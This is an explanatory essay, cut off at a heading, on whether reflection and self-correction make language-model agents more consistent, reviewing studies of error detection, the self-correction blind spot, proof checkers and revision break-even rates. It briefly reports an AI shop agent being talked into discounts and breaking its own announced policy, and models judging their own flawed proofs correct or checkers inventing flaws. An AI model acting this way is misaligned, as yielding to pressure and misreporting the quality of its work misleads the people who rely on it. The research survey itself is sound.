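# Whether reflection and self-correction make language-model agents more consistent

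## What self-correction and consistency mean

Self-correction means that a language model examines its own output and then changes it. Researchers study it as a remedy for inconsistency in language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. These agents contradict themselves, answer the same question differently at different times and lose track of their plans.

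In spring 2025, for example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked with the evaluation company Andon Labs to have Claude Sonnet 3.7 run an automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers over a chat platform, where they talked it into offering many discount codes. One employee asked whether a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made sense when 99% of the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed with the concern, and after more discussion it announced that it would simplify its prices and abolish the codes. Within days it was offering them again. Newer agents still fail in this way. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, an AI store manager in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded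 of the policy it had written.

To repair the relapse unaided, Claudius would have had to compare the new offer with the old announcement, recognise the conflict, withdraw one or the other, and leave a record that would still guide it a week later. Anthropic's account allows for more than one cause of failure. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, and memory remained a substantial problem even though the agent had tools for keeping notes. Anthropic also suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too ready to grant requests. Better notes might have been enough if the announcement was no longer in the model's context, but they would have changed little if it was still there and the customers' pleading outweighed it.

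### Models, reasoning and agents

A language model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given some text. To produce an answer, software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Usually the software samples, which means it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities or an adjusted version of them. Sampling is the main reason a model can give different answers to the same question. The software can instead pick the most probable token every time. This removes most of the variation, but tiny differences in computer arithmetic can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable.

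A language model can answer a question immediately or write out its working first. Suppose a car park holds three cars and two more arrive. A model asked for the total can write only "5", or it can write "There were three cars and two more arrived, so there are now five." This written working is called a chain of thought. Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

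The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares how a model without reasoning and a reasoning model answer a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then defends the answer line by line, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. The reasoning model tests a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settles on the coffee bean. A model that can write a fluent defence of a wrong answer may write the same defence when asked to check that answer.

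An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. The actions can be web searches, emails, commands on a computer or changes to a price list. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) lists failures in these loops that tests of single answers miss: agents repeat actions that have already failed, lose track of requirements, or drift away from what they discovered earlier. Short memory may not explain all of these failures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, separates three quantities that people often confuse: the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text the model can take in at once, and whether information persists from one step or session to the next. An agent can take in a very large amount of text at once and still have no lasting memory.

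### Five steps from draft to lasting repair

Self-correction by an agent involves five steps:

1. The model drafts an answer, a plan or an action.
2. It looks for a fault in the draft.
3. It proposes a change.
4. It decides whether the change should replace the draft.
5. It keeps the result where later steps will find it.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a critical survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, describes three stages: initial response, feedback and refinement. These correspond to the first three steps above. Some methods merge feedback and refinement by asking for a better version without asking what was wrong with the old one.

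Acceptance is a separate step because a proposed change can be worse than the draft, so a model that accepts every proposal will spoil some good answers. Keeping an accepted change hardly matters when the whole task is one question, but it matters a great deal when an agent runs a shop. The shopkeeping agent Claudius accepted a sound change to its pricing, but the change lasted less than a week.

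Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that can correct an answer would not give the correct answer in the first place. The usual reply is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one, which Kamoi and colleagues identify as the hypothesis behind self-correction. This is plainly true for some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, use the example of Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that a long logical formula comes out true. Finding such a choice can take an enormous search, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula. A pricing strategy has no such check, and judging one takes much the same knowledge as devising it. Kamoi said in Communications of the ACM's *Self-Correction in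 Large Language Models* that detecting the error is the bottleneck, which fits the finding that models often fail to correct themselves unaided.

### Where the feedback comes from

Huang and colleagues introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for when a model rereads its draft, criticises it and answers again without external feedback. External feedback is information that the model did not produce, such as the result of a software test, a page found by a search engine, or a comment from a person or another model. When Claudius reread its own notes, that was intrinsic. The employee's remark about the staff discount was external feedback, and it pointed out a problem that the agent had not identified itself. An agent that improves after such a remark has shown that it can use criticism, but not that it could have found the fault alone.

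Some experiments use outside information called an oracle label, which is the known right answer to the test question. The experimenter stops the revising as soon as an attempt matches the label, so a right answer is never revised into a wrong one. This can make a worthless method look good. Suppose a model gets a question right in 60% of independent attempts, and each "revision" is just a new attempt with no criticism in it. The chance of ending on the right answer after a draft and up to two revisions is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, if the label decides when to stop, compared with 60% if the third attempt is always the final answer. Huang and colleagues also object that anyone who already has the right answer has little reason to ask a model for it. A software test is different because a programmer can often write one without knowing the solution.

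### Four kinds of consistency

Consistency is agreement among a model's outputs, whether or not they are right. The outputs may come from repeated runs of one task, successive steps within a task, related questions, or a series of choices.

Consistency between repeated runs is the easiest kind to see. In *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) show OpenAI's GPT-4o counting the full stops in a short string of punctuation marks. Over five runs it answered 4, 3, 3, 3 and 4, but the string contains five. Two runs of an agent can also reach the same result by different routes, so Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate consistency of outcome, of the path taken and of the resources used. An auditor may care a good deal about the path, while in open-ended creative work a varied path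 may be welcome. They score an agent's outcome consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the proportion of runs in which it succeeds. The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time.

Claudius lacked consistency between the steps of one task. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes this as keeping the original requirements, the earlier evidence and the latest state in agreement as the steps accumulate. This description allows an agent to change its plan, and never changing a plan in the face of new evidence is also a fault. If Claudius had worked out that the codes brought in profitable customers and announced that it was restoring them, the new policy would have replaced the old one without contradiction.

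Answers to related questions are consistent, in roughly the sense used in logic, if no two of them contradict each other. A model that answers yes to both "Is 1.11 greater than 1.9?" and "Is 1.9 greater than 1.11?" has contradicted itself, and a reader can see this without knowing anything about decimals. The requirements are stricter for probabilities. A model that puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the chance of no rain at 50% is inconsistent because the two must add up to 100%. Consistency judged by formal rules like this one is called coherence.

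Preferences can also be coherent or incoherent. An agent that prefers supplier A to supplier B, B to C, and C to A has a preference cycle, and no ranking of the three suppliers fits its choices. Unlike the other cases, preferences may have no right answer to compare them with. An agent that ranks the suppliers A, B, C and one that ranks them C, B, A can both be coherent.

An agent can be consistent in one of these ways but not another. For example, an agent that shows the same preference cycle in every run is fully consistent between runs but incoherent within each one.

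### Why agreement is not correctness

Suppose an agent has to calculate the total for an order, and the correct total is $90. It gets $90 in 60% of runs, and $72, $80, $99 and $108 in 10% each. Its developer then adds a review step in which the model recalculates the total and always applies a 20% discount that the shop has abolished, so every run ends at $72.

| | Runs with the right total | Chance that two runs agree | Outcome consistency |
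|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review step | 60% | 40% | 0.04 |
| With the faulty review | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| With a review that always finds $90 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Neither measure of consistency distinguishes the faulty review from the sound one. Accuracy is also limited, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, because two agents can be equally accurate but differ in consistency. An agent that succeeds at the same six tasks out of ten on every run has an accuracy of 60%, and so does an agent that succeeds at each task six times in ten. The first has an outcome consistency of 1 and the second 0.04, and anyone deciding which jobs to hand over would much rather have the first.

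A vote can remove scattered errors. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed sampling several chains of thought for the same question, discarding the working and returning the most common final answer. They called this form of majority voting self-consistency. In symbols, it returns the answer *a* with the largest count Σ 1(*aᵢ* = *a*), where *a₁* to *aₘ* are the sampled answers. A vote over five independent runs of the agent before its review step, with ties broken at random, gives $90 about 84% of the time, and larger votes give it more often. With the faulty review included, a vote of any size gives $72.

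The method rests on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, notes that a model that is right only 30% of the time can still win the vote if its wrong answers are diverse. But if a single wrong answer attracts 40% of the runs, the vote will tend to return that answer, and adding runs makes the mistake more certain. In the full-stop example, the vote goes to 3. Liang and colleagues call their hypothesis "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness", and the "almost" allows for cases like this one, where the most consistent answer is wrong.

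Majority voting also needs answers that a program can count, so it suits arithmetic problems better than long tasks such as running a shop for a week. Kamoi and colleagues do not class it as self-correction, because the model never reviews or revises its earlier answers. It is still the natural alternative to self-correction, since a developer who can make five model calls may use them to revise one draft repeatedly or to generate five drafts and choose the most common answer.

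Whether self-correction makes agents more consistent is thus two questions. The first is whether it fixes mistakes, which an experimenter can test by comparing answers before and after revision with the right ones. The second is whether fixing mistakes makes an agent consistent. If a question has a single right answer, fixing every mistake makes the agent consistent, because all runs then give that answer. Fixing only some mistakes may not. For example, if an agent always gives the same wrong answer and a review corrects it in half of its runs, accuracy rises from 0 to 50%, but outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0. With preferences, there may be no mistake to fix, so there must be some other reason to expect consistency, such as the claim that an agent able to reflect on its goals would remove the conflicts between them.

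## Whether models can find their own mistakes

Self-correction depends first on how well a model can tell its good drafts from its bad ones. An agent won't repair a contradiction it fails to detect, and it will spoil sound work if it finds faults everywhere.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

*Mind the Gap* (2024) measures how much a checker adds with the generation-verification gap. This is the change in the average quality of a model's answers when those the checker rates highly are given more weight. If a model is right 60% of the time, and its checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, then out of every 100 answers the checker accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones. That makes 82% of the accepted answers right, so the gap is 22 percentage points. The gap is zero if the checker accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, however strict it is.

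The gap also depends on the model that produces the answers. If the model gives the same answer every time, the checker has no better answer to choose. If the model is right 99% of the time, the gap cannot exceed one percentage point, and the remaining mistakes are probably subtle ones that only a very good checker would catch.

Checking a proof can be easier than writing one because the reader can follow each line without having to come up with the idea. Checking the total of a column of figures is no easier than computing it, since the natural check is to add them up again. A second attempt can still help if the first went wrong by chance. A model that has copied 47 as 74 will probably catch the error on rereading. But if it has learned a false rule about sales tax, it will apply the same rule when it checks and accept the result.

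The main worry about a critic with the same weights (the numbers set during training, which hold whatever the model has learned) is that it may miss the same errors as the model it checks. If two checkers each independently miss a wrong answer 20% of the time, both miss it only 4% of the time, but if they miss the same answers, the second catches nothing that the first missed.

### Finding an error and repairing it

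Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 chains of thought in which Google's PaLM 2 sorted words alphabetically, tracked objects as people swapped them, worked out an order from clues, did arithmetic or completed sequences of brackets. Each chain was labelled with the step containing the first logical mistake, or as having no mistake. For every task except the brackets, at least three people without special expertise labelled each chain, and they agreed almost perfectly.

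Five language models then had to name the faulty step. GPT-4 did best, scoring 52.9% overall, while GPT-3.5-Turbo stayed below 15% overall however it was prompted. PaLM 2, the only model judging its own work, reached about 25%. The other models were reading PaLM 2's mistakes and also did badly, so the results show a general weakness at finding errors more than a particular difficulty with finding one's own.

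More careful checking did not reliably help. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step before judging it, its score rose from 65% to 91% on the swapped objects but fell from 68% to 10% on the ordering puzzles. Accuracy on chains without a mistake fell as the checking became more elaborate, so Tyen and colleagues suspect that each extra judgment adds another chance of a false alarm.

In the repair test, PaLM 2 was given the location of the mistake. It discarded the faulty step, sampled replacements until one differed from the original, and continued from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, while restarting from a random step corrected only 5% to 22%. PaLM 2 only had to try again in the right place, without understanding what was wrong, so "can correct them" somewhat overstates the result.

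Repair also spoiled up to 11% of the answers that had been right. On the swapped-objects task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that the method would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. They also simulated error finders of varying quality and estimated that, for most tasks, the finder must be right about 60% to 70% of the time before repair corrects more answers than it spoils, which is more often than GPT-4 was right overall.

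Older models varied widely in how well they detected their own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and a Claude model only 10%. Yet both corrected a larger share of their errors unaided than a stronger DeepSeek model did. Evidently, a model can replace a wrong answer without first reporting that it was wrong.

### The self-correction blind spot

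A model that fails to correct an error may lack the knowledge to recognize it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by testing models on the same question and the same incorrect text in two conditions. In one, the error is inserted into the model's own reply, as if the model had written it, and the model continues from there. In the other, the error is in the user's message, and the model starts a new reply.

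Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered 97.4% of school mathematics problems when an error was in the user's message and 65.5% when it was in the model's own reply, a relative drop, or blind spot, of about 33%. The average blind spot across 14 openly available non-reasoning models was 64.5%.

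The test has three sets of problems. The first contains 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as that 1 + 1 is 3. The second has 1,313 school problems with a mistake planted in the working, and the third has 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had really made. In a further condition, Tsui added the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply. The average accuracies of the 14 models were:

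| Problems | Error in own reply | Error in user's message | Own reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 50% | 91% | 96% |
| School problems | 18% | 88% | 80% |
| Harder problems | 20% | 62% | 50% |

Adding the word "Wait" cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%, without any training. The word carries no information about the error, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these mistakes.

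Tsui's explanation is that the models' training data contained very few corrections. He counted words such as "wait", "however" and "hold on" in collections of example answers used to train models. In five ordinary collections, the typical example contained none. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. People who write or choose example answers prefer polished ones, so those answers rarely show a writer correcting a mistake.

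To test this, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on 5,306 examples taken from reasoning models. The blind spot shrank by 76%, even though over 98% of the examples were unrelated to mathematics. On the school problems, accuracy after an error in the model's own reply rose from 2% to 36%. Accuracy after a user's error fell from 65% to 56%, which also makes the blind spot look smaller, but most of the improvement came from the model recovering from its own errors more often. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot without this training.

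Tsui also found signs of the effect inside two small models. He averaged the difference in their internal activity between the two conditions, then subtracted that average while the model was processing an error in its own reply. Llama's accuracy on the school problems rose from 2% to as much as 31%. "Wait" hardly changed the activity in this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

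The test behind the 64.5% figure measures how readily a model revisits its answer unprompted, not how well it reviews an answer when told to. When the error was in its own reply, the model continued writing without being asked to check and could stop at once, whereas an error in a user's message came with a fresh turn in which to solve the problem. Every item also contains an error, so the test cannot show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

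The planted errors were also easier to catch than natural ones. When Tsui presented small models with their own natural mistakes as if a user had made them, the models still corrected only 4% to 11%. He treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors they had the knowledge to catch.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in an agent's reasoning and asked for a check in every condition. In some conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's result or an entry in the agent's memory. Repeating it raised the share of cases in which the agent explicitly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the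 model's own reasoning, but rejected it 87% of the time when it also appeared as a memory.

Repeating a claim also singles it out, which gives the agent some of the help that Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2. In a follow-up with one model, marking off the repeated claim without attributing it to anyone accounted for part of the increase. The agents often reached the right answer anyway without mentioning the wrong claim, so the change made errors visible more than it improved answers. Making errors visible can still help on a long task, because a wrong figure that nobody has rejected stays in the agent's notes, where it contradicts the final answer and may mislead a later step.

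If a model misses errors partly because it treats the draft as its own, a developer can have it review the draft in a new session, where the draft is presented as someone else's text. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this based on Tsui's result. It should help with errors that the model can recognise, but if the model has learned a false rule about sales tax, it will still have that rule in the new session.

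### A mathematical account of the blind spot

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) try to derive the blind spot from how a model generates text. They describe the model's internal state after token *t* as a list of numbers *hₜ*, equal to the previous state plus an update. A matrix *Jₜ* gives the effect of a small change in one state on the next. The product of these matrices, *F*, gives the effect of an early disturbance on the state many tokens later.

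The spectral radius of *F*, written ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches certain special directions). Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1. In that case, they argue, an error in the model's own text persists or grows until the wrong continuation looks at least as likely as the right one.

They assume that the matrices are bounded in size, that the states follow the additive rule, and that the largest eigenvalue is unique. It follows by standard linear algebra that applying *F* repeatedly will eventually shrink every disturbance when ρ is below 1, and will make some disturbance grow when ρ is above 1. This result is less informative about a single pass through *F*, which is what happens when a model writes one answer. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral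 radius of 0.5, but applying it once can stretch a disturbance to about ten times its length.

The proof assumes without showing that a growing disturbance leads to an undetected error, but a growing disturbance might just as well be easier to notice. The proof also treats an error in the user's message as a different kind of input from an error in the model's reply. In Tsui's experiment, both are text earlier in the same conversation and differ only in the marker of who is speaking.

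According to a second theorem, a word such as "Wait" triggers self-correction if the relative size of the disturbance it causes, κ, is greater than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). In the proof, Petrova and Vejsiu derive the opposite inequality and then reverse it. The threshold is also zero or negative when ρ is 1 or more, which is where the blind spot should occur, so any word would meet it there. To explain Tsui's result, they use a ρ of 0.95, but under their first theorem there is no blind spot at that value.

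They do report measurements that fit the general idea, with ρ above 1 in ordinary text models that had large blind spots and below 1 in models trained by reinforcement learning that had small ones. But their figures are inconsistent. They give an average blind spot of 64.5% across four models, but elsewhere list 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4% for the same four, which average 36%. Tsui's explanation from training data has much better support, because the blind spot shrank when he changed the data.

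### Training a model to check its own proofs

The best evidence that models can find their own mistakes comes from mathematical proofs, which can reach a correct conclusion through a wrong step. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) used models with no extra training. The model writes a proof, improves it once, and is then separately instructed to list errors and gaps without fixing them. It may remove mistaken criticisms from this list before revising the proof. The system accepts a proof only after it passes the check five times.

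With this procedure, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The same models had scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% when they picked the best of 32 attempts. This comparison does not show how much the check contributed, because the procedure also gave the models different instructions, more reasoning time and repeated runs. Huang and Yang did not measure the checker's accuracy, though they noticed that it seldom missed a serious error.

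In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws. They first trained the checker on proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. If it was rewarded only for matching those scores, the checker could give a bad proof the right score but invent the flaws. So they trained another model to judge whether the reported flaws existed, and made its verdict part of the checker's reward.

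They then trained the proof writer to assess itself. Leaving aside a condition on format, its reward was

*R* = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment × quality of its reasons).

The model receives a reward of 0.24 for a worthless proof if it marks the proof as worthless and gives good reasons. It receives 0 if it marks the same proof as perfect, and 1 for a perfect proof with an accurate assessment. The reward is therefore higher for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and higher still for fixing it.

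The finished model, which both wrote and checked the proofs, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs. When the model failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the real gaps in its own proof, which the untrained version could not do.

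Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, give the clearest comparison of results with and without the check. They noticed that a model that cannot find the flaw in its own solution often can when it also sees a correct one. They therefore trained the model to give the same feedback without seeing the correct solution as it gave when it saw one. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a small model, solved science problems. The hardest problems are those it had never solved in 32 earlier attempts.

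| Check | Hardest problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Model checks itself, untrained | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Model checks itself, trained | 21.0% | 42.4% |

The untrained check was almost useless. In the mathematics version of the experiment it was also misleading, because the checker's scores rose from round to round while accuracy did not change. Training the checker raised accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 20.6% to 27.4%, a smaller gain than in science. The method needs problems with known solutions only during training. Model size may also matter. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that a model with one billion parameters often turned right solutions into wrong ones, while models with 12 billion or more made better use of their own feedback.

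*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an openly released system that checked its own proofs at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), under official competition conditions. The system combined three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, two of which acted as checkers. It accepted a proof only if all 16 of the checkers' judgments gave it full marks. Without tools or internet access, it scored 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal.

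More attempts alone would probably not have matched the gain from checking and revising. On 30 practice problems, doubling one version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 raised its total from 135 to 139 points out of 210. With eight rounds of checking and revising, the same version scored 180, although this also took many more attempts.

Moshkov and colleagues tested the checkers on 300 difficult proofs, using a panel of three models from other companies to decide which were correct. The original version of Nemotron accepted 32% of the wrong proofs and rejected 23% of the right ones. When both specially trained versions had to approve a proof, they accepted only 1% of the wrong proofs but rejected 81% of the right ones. This strictness makes sense in a search with hundreds of candidates, because a rejected proof can still be revised, while accepting a wrong proof ends the search. A checker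 that rejected good plans at the same rate would be unsuitable for a shopkeeping agent that had to get a single plan approved by a deadline.

Some mistakes got past every checker. One practice proof relied on a false symmetry and deserved no marks, yet all three versions of Nemotron gave it full marks in all eight of their judgments. In the competition, both the system's checkers and the panel of outside models gave too much credit to the system's answers to Problems 3 and 6, each of which earned one point from the official graders.

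### Whether a model is its own best critic

A model might still have information about its own errors that an outside observer lacks. Philosophers call this privileged access. A person, for example, knows that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) proposes that for a language model to have such access, its reports would have to depend on internal states that an outside observer cannot reach. One model could tell, after writing a sentence, how random its sampling had been, but it did not meet this condition because it relied on the sentence's style, and another model that read the same text did just as well.

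The results are similar for correctness. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were right. Qwen was better than Llama at judging Llama's answers. In another version, the two models were about equally good at judging either one's answers. A model's skill at judging mattered more than whether it had written the answer. Wu and Raghunathan's experiment also suggests this, since a trained checker half the size of the model it was checking did almost as well as a full-sized one.

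*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. A model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour better than explanations by different models did, even stronger ones. But a model can predict its own answer without detecting that it is wrong. For example, a model with a false rule about sales tax could predict its answer perfectly and still miss the error.

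Models' internal states contain useful information about their errors. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a philosophical paper on self-correction, cites an experiment in which a classifier read a model's internal states while the model produced an answer. The classifier scored 0.85 on a standard measure of how well a method separates right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.74 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The model's stated judgment evidently doesn't reflect all the information in its internal states. A developer with access to those states could use them to decide which answers to check again.

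The same paper cites evidence that models become more confident in an answer when they see that they gave it earlier, but also give too much weight to advice that contradicts it. An agent with both tendencies would stick with bad decisions it found in its notes and abandon good ones if a customer complained. This would fit Claudius, which dropped its discount codes after an employee questioned them but soon offered them again. However, nobody tested Claudius for either tendency.

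In *Self-Contrast*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that models' feedback on their own work was often either overconfident or highly random. Overconfident feedback leaves the error in place, while random feedback can lead two runs that start from the same draft to different answers. To address this, they had the model solve the problem from several angles, compare the solutions and turn the differences into a checklist for revision. This can expose an error that appears in only some of the solutions, but a mistake shared by all of them produces no difference to list.

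## When revising an answer helps and when it hurts

In most experiments on self-correction, every revision replaces the draft, with no step for deciding whether to accept it. The net effect then depends on how often revisions fix wrong answers, how often they spoil right ones, and how many answers were right to begin with.

### Two rates and a break-even point

Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before a round of revision, *r* the chance that revision spoils a right answer, and *c* the chance that it fixes a wrong one. Accuracy after the round is

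*a′* = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Revision raises accuracy if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *r*) and lowers it if *a* is above. At that value, the fixed point, revision corrects as many answers as it spoils.

Suppose that each round of revision spoils 5% of a model's right answers (*r* = 0.05) and fixes 30% of its wrong ones (*c* = 0.3). Out of every 100 answers, a model with 60% accuracy keeps 57 of its 60 right answers on average and fixes 12 of its 40 wrong ones, so its accuracy rises to 69%. A model with 90% accuracy keeps 85.5 of its 90 right answers and fixes 3 of its 10 wrong ones, so its accuracy falls to 88.5%. If the rates stay the same over repeated rounds, both models approach an accuracy of 0.3/0.35, or about 85.7%, and each round removes 35% of the remaining distance.

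| Starting accuracy | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.0% | 74.9% | 82.7% | 85.7% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 87.5% | 86.2% | 85.7% |

Real models can come close to these rates. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), Llama 3.1 70B revised its answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. It changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones and fixed 35.0% of its wrong ones, which puts the break-even accuracy at 86.5%. The model's accuracy started above that, at 89.3%, and fell to 88.2% after revision.

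The more accurate a model is, the harder it is for revision to improve its accuracy. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) shows that revision raises accuracy when *c* > *r* × *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the model's accuracy before revision, *c* is the share of wrong answers it fixes, and *r* is the share of right answers it spoils. The multiplier *a*/(1 − *a*) is 3 at an accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a model that spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers loses accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

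Accuracy can also level off while individual answers keep changing. At the fixed point in the example, each round changes 4.3% of all answers from right to wrong and another 4.3% from wrong to right, so about 8.6% still switch. Stav and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions. Its accuracy fell only from 35.0% to 34.5%, but 26% of its answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

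This kind of revision can make an agent less consistent between runs. An agent that always gets the same 86% of questions right and the rest wrong has an outcome consistency of 1. After one round of revision at the example's rates, it answers each question in the first group correctly in 95% of runs and each of the others correctly in 30%. Its accuracy is unchanged, but its average outcome consistency falls to 0.72. With more rounds, the chance of a right answer approaches 86% on every question, and outcome consistency approaches 0.51.

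### Whether the rates stay constant

These long-run figures assume that *r* and *c* are the same in every round and for every question, and that only the model's latest answer influences the next one. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published the same equation and tested it on eight models and eight sets of tasks. The two rates they measured in a single round closely predicted accuracy over five rounds. When they set the starting accuracy of Llama 3 8B to values from 0% to 100%, its accuracy always converged to the same final value.

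Their set-up made the assumption more likely to hold, because in each round they asked the question again and showed the model only its latest answer. An agent that can see its whole history may behave differently. With oracle labels, *r* is zero, so by the same equation accuracy climbs towards 100% as long as *c* is above zero.

The fixing rate can fall with each round if some errors are easier to fix than others, because the hard ones are left over. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, DeepSeek's correction rate levelled off at 20% after the first round, while GPT-3.5's reached 68% by the third. If DeepSeek had kept fixing 20% of its remaining errors each round, and no corrected answer became wrong again, it would have fixed 49% by the third round. The paper's explanation is that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. Errors in setting up a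 problem are harder to fix by looking again. If this holds generally, strong models have a low fixing rate as well as more right answers that revision can spoil.

How often a model fixes wrong answers and how often it keeps right ones also depend on the prompt. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) reports that prompts that raised one rate lowered the other. A developer therefore has to measure both rates with the prompt and the kind of task that the agent will face.

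### Early gains that disappeared without the right answers

By 2023, several papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues repeated some of these experiments with and without oracle labels. The model answered a question, wrote feedback on its answer, then answered again after seeing the feedback. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

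| Model and task | First answer | One round | Two rounds | With oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

Without labels, every model was less accurate after revising than before on both tasks. Llama 2, an openly available model, fell especially far on GSM8K, from 62.0% to 36.5% in two rounds. GPT-3.5's large drop on CommonSenseQA probably has to do with the wrong options, which often sound relevant to the question, so a request to find problems with the answer can push the model towards one of them.

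The two-rate model would predict GPT-4's drop on GSM8K because GPT-4 was already so accurate. It got 191 of 200 problems right at first and 183 after one round of revision. Reitich calculated that it must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones and fixed at most 9 wrong answers. With labels, it could not change any right answers to wrong ones, so its rise to 195 means it fixed exactly four.

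Huang and colleagues also tried other wordings of the review prompt, but none improved the results. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain why it was correct or incorrect, its GSM8K score fell by only half a point.

Some of the earlier gains from revision came from a poor first prompt. In one experiment, Madaan and colleagues asked a model to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but they did not clearly tell it in the first prompt to use all of them. The feedback step then identified the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues repeated this with GPT-3.5, the share of concepts covered rose from 53.0% to 61.1% over seven calls to the model. Adding the full requirement to the first prompt gave 81.8% in one call, and revising that draft lowered coverage to 75.1%.

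### Spending the same calls on a vote

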